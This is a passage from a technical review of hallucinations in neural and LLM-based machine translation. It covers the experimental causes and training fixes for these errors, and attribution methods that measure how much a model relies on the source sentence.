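Later experiments tested which changes to the input harm translation. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) took 200 sentences that a Romanian–English model translated well and inserted either a very common Romanian word or a placeholder for a word outside the model's vocabulary. The placeholder did far more harm, especially near the start of the sentence. The model's BLEU score fell as low as about 30, while an Estonian–English model stayed above 50 in the same test. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations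 in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) showed that ordinary typing errors (misspellings and stray capital letters) can cause hallucinations in an English–Chinese model, as can inserted words.

A model can still translate most sentences after a word is added to them. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) asked what distinguishes the sentences it can't. They hypothesised that the model had memorised these sentences instead of learning how to translate them. To measure memorisation, they trained ten German–English models, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a collection of 160,000. A sentence's memorisation value is the average score of its translations from models that had trained on it, minus the average from models that had not. A value near zero means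 that the models could translate the sentence about as well without training on it.

They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and added each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the beginning of each sentence. At least one of the added words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the random ones. In total, the insertions caused 431 hallucinations in the memorised sentences and 1 in the random ones. The gap depends on how translations are scored when calculating memorisation. The number of affected sentences was 51 versus 1 with a measure based on overlapping characters, 42 versus 2 with BLEU, and 8 versus 4 when a translation had to match the reference exactly.

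The researchers experimentally added the word, but they did not manipulate memorisation, because they selected sentences the model had already memorised. Those sentences were also odd. One was "mjam" repeated four times, with "gobble" repeated four times as its translation, and another was a list of powers of two. Being unusual may explain both why the model memorised sentences like these and why they are fragile.

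These tests also create conditions that may be uncommon in practice. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) notes that hallucinations are hard to observe in clean, unaltered text, which is why several researchers altered the source or added noise to the training data.

### Unfamiliar subject matter

Users regularly give translation systems text unlike their training data. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a neural and a phrase-based statistical German–English system on each of five kinds of text (law, medicine, software, the Koran and film subtitles), then tested every system on all five. The neural medical system scored 39.4 BLEU on medical text but 3.9 on law and 1.4 on subtitles. The statistical medical system scored slightly higher on medical text, at 43.5, and kept more of its quality on the others, with 10.2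 on law and 5.8 on subtitles.

The systems differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as in their scores. For the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the neural system trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained on software wrote "Switches to paused". The statistical medical system wrote "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously useless. The neural systems were not always fluent either, and the one trained on law produced "Sughum gravecorn".

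Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison with the Transformer, a newer neural architecture, and counted the hallucinations. They trained a neural and a statistical system on 1.1 million medical sentence pairs and tested them on the other four subjects. This time the two systems had almost the same average BLEU on the unfamiliar subjects, 11.7 for the neural and 11.8 for the statistical.

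The main author then rated a random sample of 100 sentences per subject without knowing which system had produced each translation. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. On medical text, 2% of the neural translations and 1% of the statistical ones were hallucinations, compared with 35% and 4% on unfamiliar text. The rater also classed 2% of the human reference translations as hallucinations, which is a rough estimate of the method's background error.

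One neural hallucination turned "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") into a statement about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with renal impairment. Other hallucinations affected only part of a sentence. For example, a German sentence compared Turkey's production with China's, and the neural system wrote that Turkey's production was 1.3% of "a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". These cells are commonly used to manufacture drugs, so the word "Chinese" probably triggered a familiar medical phrase.

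To check whether the test texts were simply harder to translate, Müller and colleagues trained further systems on all five subjects. The neural average on the four non-medical subjects rose from 11.7 to 35.4 BLEU, so most of the collapse came from the missing training data, although the Koran and subtitles remained difficult, at 15.9 and 18.5. Unknown words do not explain the collapse well. About 20% of the words in the software texts and 19% of those in the Koran were absent from the medical training data, yet the medical system scored 17.1 on the software texts and 1.1 on the Koran.

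The gap between 35% and 4% overstates how much more faithful the statistical system was. On unfamiliar text, 57% of its translations were inadequate, compared with 84% of the neural ones. Most of its inadequate translations didn't count as hallucinations because their English was broken. In the Koran test, the rater judged 2% of the statistical system's translations fluent, compared with 36% of the neural system's.

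Training on too little text has much the same effect as training on text about the wrong subject. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and statistical English–Spanish systems on between about 0.4 million and 386 million words. With the least data, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the statistical one 16.4. With the most, the neural system led by 31.1 to 28.4. The neural system trained on the least data translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" as a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With about 6 million words, it produced a believable Spanish headline, but about a Syrian strategy ("Estrategia siria") instead of a Republican one. With still more data, it translated the phrase correctly.

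Even with ample data, Koehn and Knowles found signs of unfaithfulness in a neural German–English system that scored 34.5 BLEU, the same as a statistical system. Using automatic word alignment, they estimated that the neural system dropped 3,769 of 64,379 source words and the statistical system 2,274. The neural system's output for an unknown verb was also more misleading. In a sentence about police closing in on a man, the statistical system left the verb "einkesselte" in German, while the neural system produced "police stabbed him".

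LLMs reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Salute the Classic* (2024) trained an LLM further on translations from one subject at a time and tested it on others. It translated unfamiliar text better than a dedicated translation model, but its translations still got markedly worse, with errors that included hallucinations as well as wrong terminology and style.

### Mismatched training pairs

Developers gather much of their training text from websites, using software that often pairs a sentence with the wrong translation. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, examined 200 sentence pairs from a raw German–English web collection. Only 23% were acceptable, and in 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other. Adding this collection to an equal amount of clean data raised a statistical system's BLEU score by 1.2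 points but lowered a neural system's by 9.9, from 27.2 to 17.3.

To find out which faults were responsible, they created each type artificially and added it in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data. Mismatched pairs did surprisingly little harm. When they added a full copy of the clean data with the sentences on one side shuffled, half of all the training pairs were wrong, but the neural system lost only 1.9 BLEU. Pairs whose "translation" was an untranslated copy of the German were far worse. Adding 5% of these lowered the score by 9.6 BLEU, and adding 100% lowered it by 24.0, to 3.2. With 20% added, the system copied 60% of the test sentences instead of translating them.

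The difference may arise because a model can learn copying as a rule, whereas shuffled pairs contain no rule linking source and target. Beam search also favours the copy because each source has only one exact copy but many correct translations.

Khayrallah and Koehn measured overall quality and copying, not hallucination, and an average loss of 1.9 BLEU could hide a few very bad translations. To look for these, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 wrong pairs (about 12% of the total) to their 160,000 German–English ones. They used four patterns, which differed in whether the same source or the same target recurred. They then checked by hand how each model translated 21 source sentences. These were the repeated sources in the two patterns that repeat sources, but they did not appear in the training data for the other two.

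| Wrong pairs added to the training data | German–English: result on 21 sources | English–German: result on 21 sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different unrelated target | 7 hallucinations | 3 hallucinations |
| 21 targets, each attached to 1,000 different unrelated sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training target | 2 hallucinations, both exact copies of a training target |
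| 21 sources, each attached to 1,000 different unrelated targets | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | 10 oscillatory hallucinations |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The model reproduced the wrong targets | The model reproduced the wrong targets |

Training on repeated targets produced detached hallucinations. The model translated the German for "this is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid in future" as a sentence about a football player who had never experienced such a victory. This source was not in the training data, but the data paired each of a few English sentences with a thousand unrelated sources, and the model had apparently learned that those sentences could follow almost anything. The noise argument in the theory section predicted this result.

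Repeating source sentences in the training data with a different target each time caused oscillation, in which the output repeats a phrase. For the same German sentence, the model produced "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades", followed by similar phrases. Raunak and colleagues suggest that having to produce a different target each time destabilises the decoder. Bayes' rule offers a compatible explanation. A source that occurs with a thousand unrelated targets doesn't help predict any of them, so the model predicts typical English text. The most probable continuation at each step is then a common phrase such as "has been in the", which makes the same phrase likely to follow again.

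Noise in the training data hardly changed the scores on an ordinary test set. The German–English model scored 33.65 BLEU without noise, and the four noisy models scored between 33.26 and 34.03. A developer who relied on that test would not have noticed that a model had learned to write about football in reply to unrelated sentences. The link between each noise pattern and the type of output is firmer than the differences in frequency between patterns, which are uncertain because they rest on only 21 test sentences. The effect of repeated targets was also much weaker in translation into German than into English.

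The fault can also spread from one model to the next, because developers often train models on other models' translations. To estimate the number of faulty translations, Raunak and colleagues used an automatic method that flags those with little similarity to their source that also either repeat themselves or occur with several different sources. It flagged 41 of the original 160,000 pairs. When models translated the same sources, it flagged 120 outputs from a model trained without added noise and 688 from the model trained with repeated targets. When a model trained with the same type of noise translated a million English sentences into German to create new training pairs, the method flagged 7,280 outputs. It could flag at most 1% of the outputs, or 10,000, so the true number may be higher.

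### Scoring whole translations during training

In the experiments so far, the training method stayed the same. Wang and Sennrich changed it to test the effect of exposure bias, the result of training only on correct beginnings. They first trained models in the usual way, word by word, and then continued with minimum risk training. In this method, the model writes several complete translations ỹ of a source x, and the software compares each one with the reference y. Training lowers the expected discrepancy, called the risk:

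risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

Here Δ is 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score, and the sum runs over four sampled translations, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. As an invented example with two candidates, suppose the model gives a hallucination a probability of 0.6 and a sound translation 0.4, and their discrepancies are 0.95 and 0.30. The risk is 0.69. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 0.56. Because the translations are sampled from the model, it learns from translations that it began itself, including those that began badly.

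Wang and Sennrich used the same medical training data as Müller and colleagues and tested on the same unfamiliar topics. Two bilingual raters judged 500 translations from each system. Minimum risk training reduced the hallucination rate from 35% to 29% in a model trained without label smoothing and from 33% to 26% in one trained with it. Both reductions were statistically significant. The raters agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the change.

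In one example, the German source is an instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth. The ordinary model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning from a medicine leaflet. After minimum risk training, the model produced "Do not apply to dleugner", with a garbled form of "Ableugner", the German word for a denier. The second translation is no better as English, but readers can see that something has gone wrong.

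Another measurement indicates why a hallucination can continue once it has begun. The researchers paired non-medical source sentences with random, unrelated sentences from the medical test set, and calculated the probability the model would give each word of the random sentence as a translation. The model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only in the first few words. After that, words from the two sentences got about the same probability. When the source was medical, the early gap was much larger, which helps to explain why hallucinations were rare on medical text. Minimum risk training widened the gap at later words.

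Hallucinations also became more common as the search widened. With ordinary training and label smoothing, 27% of translations were hallucinations when the software kept one candidate, 33% when it kept four and 39% when it kept fifty. A wider search is more likely to keep a hallucination despite its improbable first words, after which its score falls little further behind those of other candidates. Minimum risk training lowered the three figures to 24%, 26% and 32%.

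About four-fifths of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training, so exposure bias is at most part of the explanation. This training exposes a model to its own partial translations, but it also replaces the word-by-word loss with a score for the whole sentence, and either change could have reduced the hallucinations.

Müller and colleagues also tried reconstruction, a training goal that requires the model to be able to recover the source from its translation. In terms of Bayes' rule, this rewards a high P(x | y). The hallucination rate on unfamiliar text fell from 35% to 29%, the same improvement as in one of the minimum risk experiments, but the translations became less fluent. Two other methods, one of which trained a second model on the first one's translations, made the output more fluent but left the hallucination rate at 33% and 37%.

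BLEU is a poor guide to these effects. In Wang and Sennrich's experiments, label smoothing alone raised the average BLEU score on unfamiliar text by 1.5 points but lowered the hallucination rate by only 2 percentage points. Minimum risk training without label smoothing raised BLEU by 0.5 points and lowered the hallucination rate by 6 percentage points. *Progressive Translation* (2023) trains models to write intermediate sequences before the final translation. The simpler version of this method scored lower on BLEU than the full version but hallucinated about as often or less.

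### Training LLM translators on their own hallucinations

Recent work on LLM translators more often uses preference training, which shows a model two translations of the same source and teaches it to favour one. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025), a paper from Apple, applies this training to ALMA-7B-R to reduce hallucinations. Other researchers had already adapted ALMA-7B-R, an LLM, for translation.

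Hallucinations in this model were so rare that the researchers had to translate between 2 million (for Chinese) and 10 million (for German) English news sentences per target language to collect enough of them. A quality estimation program, BLASER 2.0-QE, rated how close each translation was in meaning to its source on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted translations rated 2.5 or lower as hallucinations. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones.

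For each flagged sentence, the model then sampled 40 new translations with some randomness, and a second program chose the one closest in meaning to the source. If that translation passed the BLASER test, it became the preferred translation and the hallucination became the rejected one. This almost always worked, so the model could usually translate the sentences it had first gotten wrong. The process needed no human translations and yielded about 16,600 pairs across Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese.

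The training loss has two parts:

loss = −log σ(β × log [P(preferred | x) / P(rejected | x)]) − log P(preferred | x)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the ratio counts. The first part widens the gap between the two translations. The second part is the ordinary loss from the theory section, applied to the preferred translation. The researchers also gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in quality.

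On about half a million new sentences per language, the average hallucination rate fell from 0.127% to 0.005%, or from 599 cases per language to 24. The rate also fell by 89% for translation into French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data. However, the average on COMET, a family of automatic scores for general translation quality, dropped from 81.8 to 80.8. Mixing in the preference data originally used to train the model brought the average back up to 81.6 without raising the hallucination rate.

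For these failures, making good translations more likely was much less effective than also making the model's own bad ones less likely. With only the second part of the loss, the model trained on good translations of the sentences it had got wrong. The average hallucination rate fell only to 0.078%, and the number of hallucinations rose in Czech, German and Icelandic. With only the first part, hallucinations fell sharply in four languages but rose from 186 to 83,836 in Russian. The ratio of the good translation's probability to the bad one's can improve while both become improbable, which leaves room for some third output. With both parts, the average rate fell to 0.005%.

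The 96% reduction applies to severe errors, and the benefit is smaller for milder ones. When Tang and colleagues used a stricter standard that flagged more translations, the rate fell from 1.067% to 0.271%, a reduction of 75%. Depending on the language, between 58% and 86% of the original hallucinations were oscillatory, meaning that they repeated phrases, which a reader would usually notice. The same program, BLASER, chose the training examples and counted the remaining hallucinations, so the model could have learned to score well on BLASER. However, a separate check for repeated phrases also found an improvement.

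Their data also indicate that a hallucination depends on more than the difficulty of the source sentence. Of the 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations in Chinese in one set, no more than 17 did so in any of the other four languages. Quotation marks made hallucinations significantly more likely in Chinese, Czech and Russian, but not in German or Icelandic.

### When the training score misses the error

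Preference training depends on a score to decide which translation is better. In *M²PO*, a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether common quality estimation programs are reliable enough to provide that score. They used HalOmi, Dale and colleagues' annotated collection. As a further measure of faithfulness, they had an LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, give each translation a "coverage score" from 0 to 100, estimating how much of the source's meaning it preserved.

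Two leading programs, XCOMET and KIWI-XXL, reliably identified nearly perfect and completely wrong translations. But for translations with coverage scores between 30 and 80, the programs' scores no longer rose steadily with faithfulness, and some flawed translations scored high. Including partial omissions lowered the correlation with the human labels for omission from 0.66 to 0.54 for KIWI-XXL and from 0.73 to 0.62 for XCOMET.

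Wang and colleagues call this a systematic blind spot, which is somewhat too strong. On average, KIWI-XXL gave 64 points to translations without omissions, 36 to those with partial omissions and 9 to those with full ones, so it does penalise partial omissions. The problem lies in its scores for individual translations, which are what preference training compares. The coverage score's correlation for omission also dropped, from 0.80 to 0.72.

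One example is a German recycling notice that asks people to hand in only completely emptied containers ("nur restentleerte Gebinde"). One translation, "Please submit emptied containers for recycling", leaves out "only" and "completely". Another keeps "only" but uses the awkward verb "contribute". The quality metric KIWI-XXL scored the first 69 and the second 45. A model trained on that preference would learn to favour translations that drop "only".

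To correct the score, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, another LLM, sort each translation into one of four levels of faithfulness and multiplied its KIWI-XXL score by 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1 accordingly. They combined the result with the model's own confidence, which counted for more as training went on. For each source, they ranked eight candidate translations, four from GPT-4o-mini and four from the model in training. They paired the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst and so on, so that the model also learned from translations with moderate errors.

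The penalty is not always large enough to correct the ranking. The first recycling translation received the second-highest level, which lowered its score from 69 to about 49 (69 × 0.7), still above the 45 points of the translation that kept "only". The penalty did reverse the ranking for a Chinese translation that left the English word "evacuated" in the middle of a sentence. Its score fell from 80 to 24, below the 74 points of a faithful competing translation.

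The researchers trained GemmaX2-28-9B, an LLM specialised in translation, on about 20,000 source texts for translation between English and Chinese, German and Japanese. After ordinary preference training with KIWI-XXL, 6.1% of the model's test translations fell in the range where partial errors are common, compared with 3.0% after training with the new method. In a blind evaluation of 450 translations, human experts rated 89% of the new model's output as fully faithful, compared with 73% of the original model's. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so these percentages do not estimate how often errors occur in general.

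The most informative test removed the faithfulness levels and kept everything else. The average coverage score fell from 97.87 to 96.99, slightly below the 97.13 that ordinary preference training had achieved. In this experiment, the gain in coverage depended on telling the model which translations were faithful, and the more elaborate pairing alone did not produce it. A version that used only openly available models showed the same pattern, scoring 97.37 with the levels and 96.83 without them. These differences are small, and every system scored above 95. One LLM also supplied the training labels and another supplied the coverage scores.

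### Which causes the experiments isolate

Some kinds of training noise are enough to cause hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues' models differed only in the 21,000 added pairs, and the model without them produced no hallucinations on the same test sentences. The rise from 2% to 35% and the control with all five subjects show that unfamiliar subject matter is also enough when a model is trained on a narrow range of text. But these causes, found in small experimental models, may not be the usual ones in large commercial models. Nobody in these experiments traced a hallucination from a deployed system back to particular training pairs.

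It is harder to establish whether pressure towards fluency is itself a cause. Müller and colleagues' comparison comes closest among the older experiments, because the statistical and neural systems had the same training data and the same unfamiliar input. The statistical system hallucinated far less, even though it had an explicit component that rewarded fluent English. Rewarding fluency is therefore not enough to produce hallucinations if the system must also account for every source word. The comparison fits a more limited claim, that neural models' fluency hides failures that were obvious from the broken English of older systems.

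The preference experiments hold the model and the source sentences constant and change what training rewards. They show that the training goal matters even for a capable LLM, but they do not vary fluency by itself. Wang and colleagues added information about faithfulness to the score without reducing how much it rewarded fluent text, and Tang and colleagues penalised hallucinations that were often not fluent. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on the same clean translations, give some of them much more monolingual text in the target language, and count the unfaithful outputs on familiar sources. None of these experiments did that or counted reversals separately.

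## Measurements of how much a model relies on the source

The experiments on training data and subject matter show which conditions produce hallucinations, but not what happens inside the model. If exposure bias is the cause, the model relies mainly on its own earlier words while hallucinating. Researchers can check this by estimating source contribution, the share of the influence on each prediction that comes from the source.

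### Dividing a prediction into shares

The first explicit estimate of this division came from Voita, Sennrich and Titov, in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. For target word number t, write Rₜ(source) for the total credit that goes to source words and Rₜ(target) for the total that goes to earlier target words. Then:

Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(target) = 1

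The first target word has no predecessors, so its source share is 1. The average over all the target words gives a figure for the sentence. Here is an illustration with invented numbers for the German source "Die Fenster weit öffnen" ("Open the windows wide"):

| Target | Source share of each word | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful: "Open the windows wide" | 100%, 60%, 80%, 80% | 80% |
| Detached: "The staff were friendly" | 100%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 40% |

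Part of a faithful translation is also attributed to earlier target words, because grammar and word order depend on them. In the detached sentence, "The staff were" is almost enough to predict "friendly", regardless of the German source.

### Relevance propagation

Voita and colleagues calculated the shares with relevance propagation, a method first developed for image recognition. It starts from the score of the model's preferred next word and works backwards through the layers of the network. At each step, it divides a unit's credit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their positive inputs. For example, if a unit has a credit of 0.4 and positive inputs of 3 and 1, the units that supplied those inputs receive 0.3 and 0.1. The total credit stays the same at every step, and all of it ends up on the source words and the earlier target words.

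The researchers trained English–French models on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. The source share fell steadily over the sentence and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. They expected this because, as the translation gets longer, it becomes easier to tell which source words to use next but harder to continue fluently. A low share late in a sentence is therefore normal.

Models trained on more data had higher source shares and drew on fewer source words at a time. During training, the share first fell, then rose, then changed slowly. This order would make sense if a model picks up common target-language patterns before it learns to translate, but the measurements do not establish that it does.

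To imitate a hallucination, Voita and colleagues replaced the beginning of the translation with the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source share dropped sharply, even when the unrelated beginning was one token long. It dropped least in a model with minimum risk training, the method that Wang and Sennrich found to reduce hallucinations. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the source share, whereas replacing source words lowered it. Models seem to rely less on a kind of context that was unreliable in training, as the exposure bias explanation predicts. But the researchers supplied the unrelated beginnings themselves, so the test shows how a model continues from them but not how it comes to produce them.

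### ALTI+

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, introduced a second method, ALTI+. Inside each layer of a Transformer, the new vector (list of numbers) for a word is a sum of pieces, one from each input, plus a constant. ALTI+ gives more credit to the pieces that lie closer to the result. If ‖y‖ is the size of the resulting vector and dⱼ is the distance between it and piece j, the share of piece j is:

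cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖ − dⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖ − dₖ)

Suppose the result has a size of 10 and three pieces lie at distances of 4, 8 and 12. They score 6, 2 and 0, so their shares are 75%, 25% and 0%. To trace credit back to the original words, the method multiplies the shares along each route through the layers and adds up the products.

When Ferrando and colleagues disturbed a German–English model by inserting an unknown-word token into the target, the resulting hallucinations had much lower source shares than normal translations. A model covering 100 languages also had markedly lower source shares when translating from English into Zulu and Xhosa than in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that the model processes the beginning of a translation in a language with little training data much as it processes a disturbed beginning, but they say this needs more research.

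### Hallucinations that models produce unprompted

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2023), Dale, Voita and colleagues tested the idea on natural errors. They used ALTI+ to calculate the average source share for each of the 3,415 suspicious German–English translations that Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had asked professionals to classify.

Source share detected fully detached hallucinations much better than the model's confidence did. With the threshold set to catch 90% of them, 67.4% of the translations flagged by source share were fully detached, compared with 31.0% for confidence. A reviewer would therefore read about 134 flagged translations, rather than 290, to find 90 such hallucinations. For hallucinations of all kinds, source share was no better than confidence, with 12.5% of flags correct against 13.9%. Partly detached translations fell into two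 groups, one scoring like fully detached translations and the other like ordinary errors, which scored much like correct translations.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues obtained a conflicting result in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They collected 2,200 pairs of English–Chinese outputs from the same model, each with a normal translation and a hallucination that appeared after they made small changes to the source. Measured by relevance propagation, the source share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

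The two studies differ in language pair, measuring method and the origin of the hallucinations, so it is unclear which difference matters. Xu and colleagues think the forced beginnings in the earlier test may not resemble what a model writes by itself. That would not explain the result for natural German–English hallucinations, where a low source share was a good sign that the output was fully detached from the source.

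The hallucinations differed from normal translations in which source words the model used. A few words, mostly near the start of the source, received much of the credit, and this pattern hardly changed from one target word to the next. In a normal translation, the credit moves through the source as the translation proceeds. Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on these patterns, using only artificially induced hallucinations. It also recognised natural hallucinations in legal texts and talks.

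Tang, Fomicheva and Specia seem to have found the reverse in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*. In their Romanian–English model, hallucinations drew on source words in a more scattered way than good translations did. The two findings may be compatible, because Tang and colleagues measured each target word separately, whereas Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole output. For example, in a good translation of a four-word source, each target word might draw on only one source word, different each time, so the contributions are concentrated for each target word but even overall. In a hallucination, every target word might draw equally on the first two source words, which makes the contributions more scattered for each target word but more concentrated overall.

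### Why attention is a fragile guide

Attention weights take much less computation to obtain than either kind of share, because the model calculates them anyway. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) uses them to look for unusual translations. It averages the attention that each source word received and measures how much of that attention would have to move to match a normal pattern, a kind of calculation called optimal transport.

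Their detector first measures how far the model's attention is from perfectly even, using half the sum of the absolute differences. If four source words receive 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the distance from 25% each is 0.6, meaning that 60% of the attention would have to move to make it even. If this distance is not extreme, the detector compares the translation with up to 1,000 good translations of similar length by the same model, and averages the distances to the four closest.

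Guerreiro and colleagues compared the detector with ALTI+ on the German–English collection. Each score below is the percentage chance that a method rates a random hallucination of that type as more suspicious than a random other translation, so guessing would score 50.

| Type of hallucination | Optimal transport on attention | Source share (ALTI+) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 96.6 | 98.2 |
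| Mostly detached | 78.9 | 73.8 |
| Oscillatory | 85.7 | 71.4 |

This evidence suggests that attention is the better guide overall, but Dale and colleagues found that the same detector was close to chance at detecting hallucinations across the 18 translation directions of HalOmi. The model they tested placed a lot of attention on the end-of-source token, but excluding this token did not help much.

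The model multiplies each attention weight by a vector that carries the word's content, so a word's contribution depends on both. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of size 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of size 5 contributes 1. Ferrando and colleagues found that models put high attention on the end-of-sentence token mostly when they were relying on the earlier target words. That token's vector is close to zero, so attending to it lets the model skip the source. When the researchers used attention to match source and target words, the error rate against human word alignments was 47.7%, compared with 38.8% for their own measure.

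Heavy attention to an empty token could still be a useful warning, but its meaning varies between models. Xu and colleagues built one version of their classifier from relevance propagation and another from attention. On the same scale as in the table, the relevance version scored 91.4 for German–English and 96.5 for English–Chinese, while the attention version scored 70.1 and 68.6. Outside translation, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that high attention is most informative about hallucinations when the vector it weights is large.

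### Shares in LLM translators

An LLM translator's input may include an instruction and worked examples as well as the source. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, applied ALTI to LLaMA-2, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and to versions of Tower, which is LLaMA-2 trained further on translation. Each input contained five example translations.

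In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first example instead of translating the source. The output was fluent and in the right language, but the source contributed only about a quarter as much to it as that example did. Zaranis and colleagues found other such cases by looking for unusual contribution shares, but they did not measure how reliably a low source share identifies hallucinations.

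Earlier examples had more influence than later ones. In models not trained on translated text, the first example contributed more than any other in over 95% of cases. Training on translations reduced the influence of the examples, while training on the same amount of text without translations had little effect.

LLM translators generally draw on the source. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), which used relevance propagation to study gender-neutral translation, left the source words out of its comparison because they always contributed most. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) nevertheless attributes unfaithful LLM translations to insufficient focus on the source, and proposes ways to increase that focus that require more computation. Its scope is narrow, since it did not vary the instructions and used only one decoding method.

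Some LLM failures cannot be explained by neglect of the source. The refusals to translate swear words that Vasileva and Sim recorded depend heavily on the source, since the swear word triggers them. When an LLM invents a detail, such as that someone bought a television box on Tmall, the link between the product and the shop presumably comes from its training. A method that attributes the whole output to the source and earlier target words cannot separately measure the influence of that training.

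*TPA* (2025) describes a finer division for LLMs that answer questions from retrieved documents. It splits each word's probability among seven origins. Four are parts of the text, including the question and the documents, and three are parts of the network, such as the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. A similar division might show whether "Tmall" came from the source or from the model's general knowledge, but *TPA* does not test translation. Other recent work also studies related tasks. For example, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) trains simple classifiers on attention patterns in two speech models.

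### Does low source use cause hallucinations?

A low source share could be a cause of detached output, a result of it, or a side effect of something else. The test with unrelated beginnings shows that it can be a result, because the source share fell when the researchers changed the target words. In a natural hallucination, an early wrong word may also lower the share for the rest of the sentence. An average over the sentence cannot show whether the wrong word or the low share came first.

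An unfamiliar source could also cause both low source use and hallucination, because words that a model has learned little about can contribute little to its predictions. Low source use is then part of how the hallucination arises, but the underlying problem is the gap in what the model has learned. Making the model rely more on those words would not necessarily help.

Dale and colleagues showed that source share can help repair translations. For each of 200 source sentences, they had the model generate ten alternatives with parts of the network randomly switched off, and kept the one with the highest source share. More than half of the original translations were hallucinations, and this procedure cut the number of hallucinations by a factor of at least 2.5. It did about as well as choosing with a quality estimation program. But choosing among ten outputs does not change how the model works,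 and a translation may have a high source share because it is faithful, rather than the reverse.

Tang, Fomicheva and Specia came closer to a causal test by changing how their Romanian–English model used the source. They trained it further with a penalty for drawing on source words in a scattered way and, for comparison, trained a second copy without the penalty. Because they had no reference translations, they translated the output back into Romanian with Google Translate and compared the result with the source. On sentences where human raters had given the original translation a very low score, the penalty raised BLEU from 10.7 to 24.5.

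This suggests that the way a model uses the source affects how faithful its output is. However, BLEU also rose from 35.3 to 44.9 on the other sentences, so the penalty may have improved translation in general. The experiment did not count hallucinations after training, and it changed how focused the source use was, not the size of the source share.

Removing the source shows more directly whether a word depends on it. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) does this for sign language translation, comparing the probability of each translated word with and without the video. If "station" has a probability of 0.90 with the source and 0.85 without it, the model could have predicted the word from context. That prediction may still be correct, so even this test identifies unsupported words only indirectly.

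The evidence fits a feedback loop better than a single cause. When a model processes the source poorly or makes an early mistake, the source has less influence on the translation, and the next words follow the mistake. Hallucinations can also arise in other ways, since some in the English–Chinese experiment had normal or raised source shares.

### Small additions, omissions and reversals

Averaging the source share over a whole translation hides small additions. Suppose that 18 words of a 20-word translation each have a source share of 60%, and two invented words each have 20%. The average is 56%, well within the range of ordinary variation. If all 20 words were invented, the average would be 20%.

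Real scores show the same problem. In one English–Spanish example from HalOmi, the model turned a timestamp into a sentence about a social security bill, and the translation had an average source share of 0.23. A correct translation of a remark about Wikipedia scored 0.64, but so did a sentence in which the annotators had marked *de Representantes* as hallucinated. The English mentioned a former "Speaker of the House", so the two words arguably just spell out what "House" means. Either way, the score doesn't show that the model added them. Looking at each word's share separately is more promising, and Dale and colleagues found that it identified hallucinated words better than the model's confidence did.

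Omissions call for a different calculation, because a missing word has no source share to measure and the words that remain may all be well supported by the source. Dale and colleagues therefore reversed the measure and calculated how much the model had used each source word. In one example, the Spanish translation kept a sentence about the discovery of a tomb but dropped the next one, which said that robbers had left the tomb almost untouched. The ordinary source share was an unremarkable 0.56, but the reversed measure was 0.29, about half its value for the correct translation. The reversed measure did not detect a shorter omission, the phrase "in a way", for which it was 0.61.

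The reversed measure was the best of those tested for detecting omissions, but it has a limit. A model can use a source word to work out the grammar or the topic without translating it.

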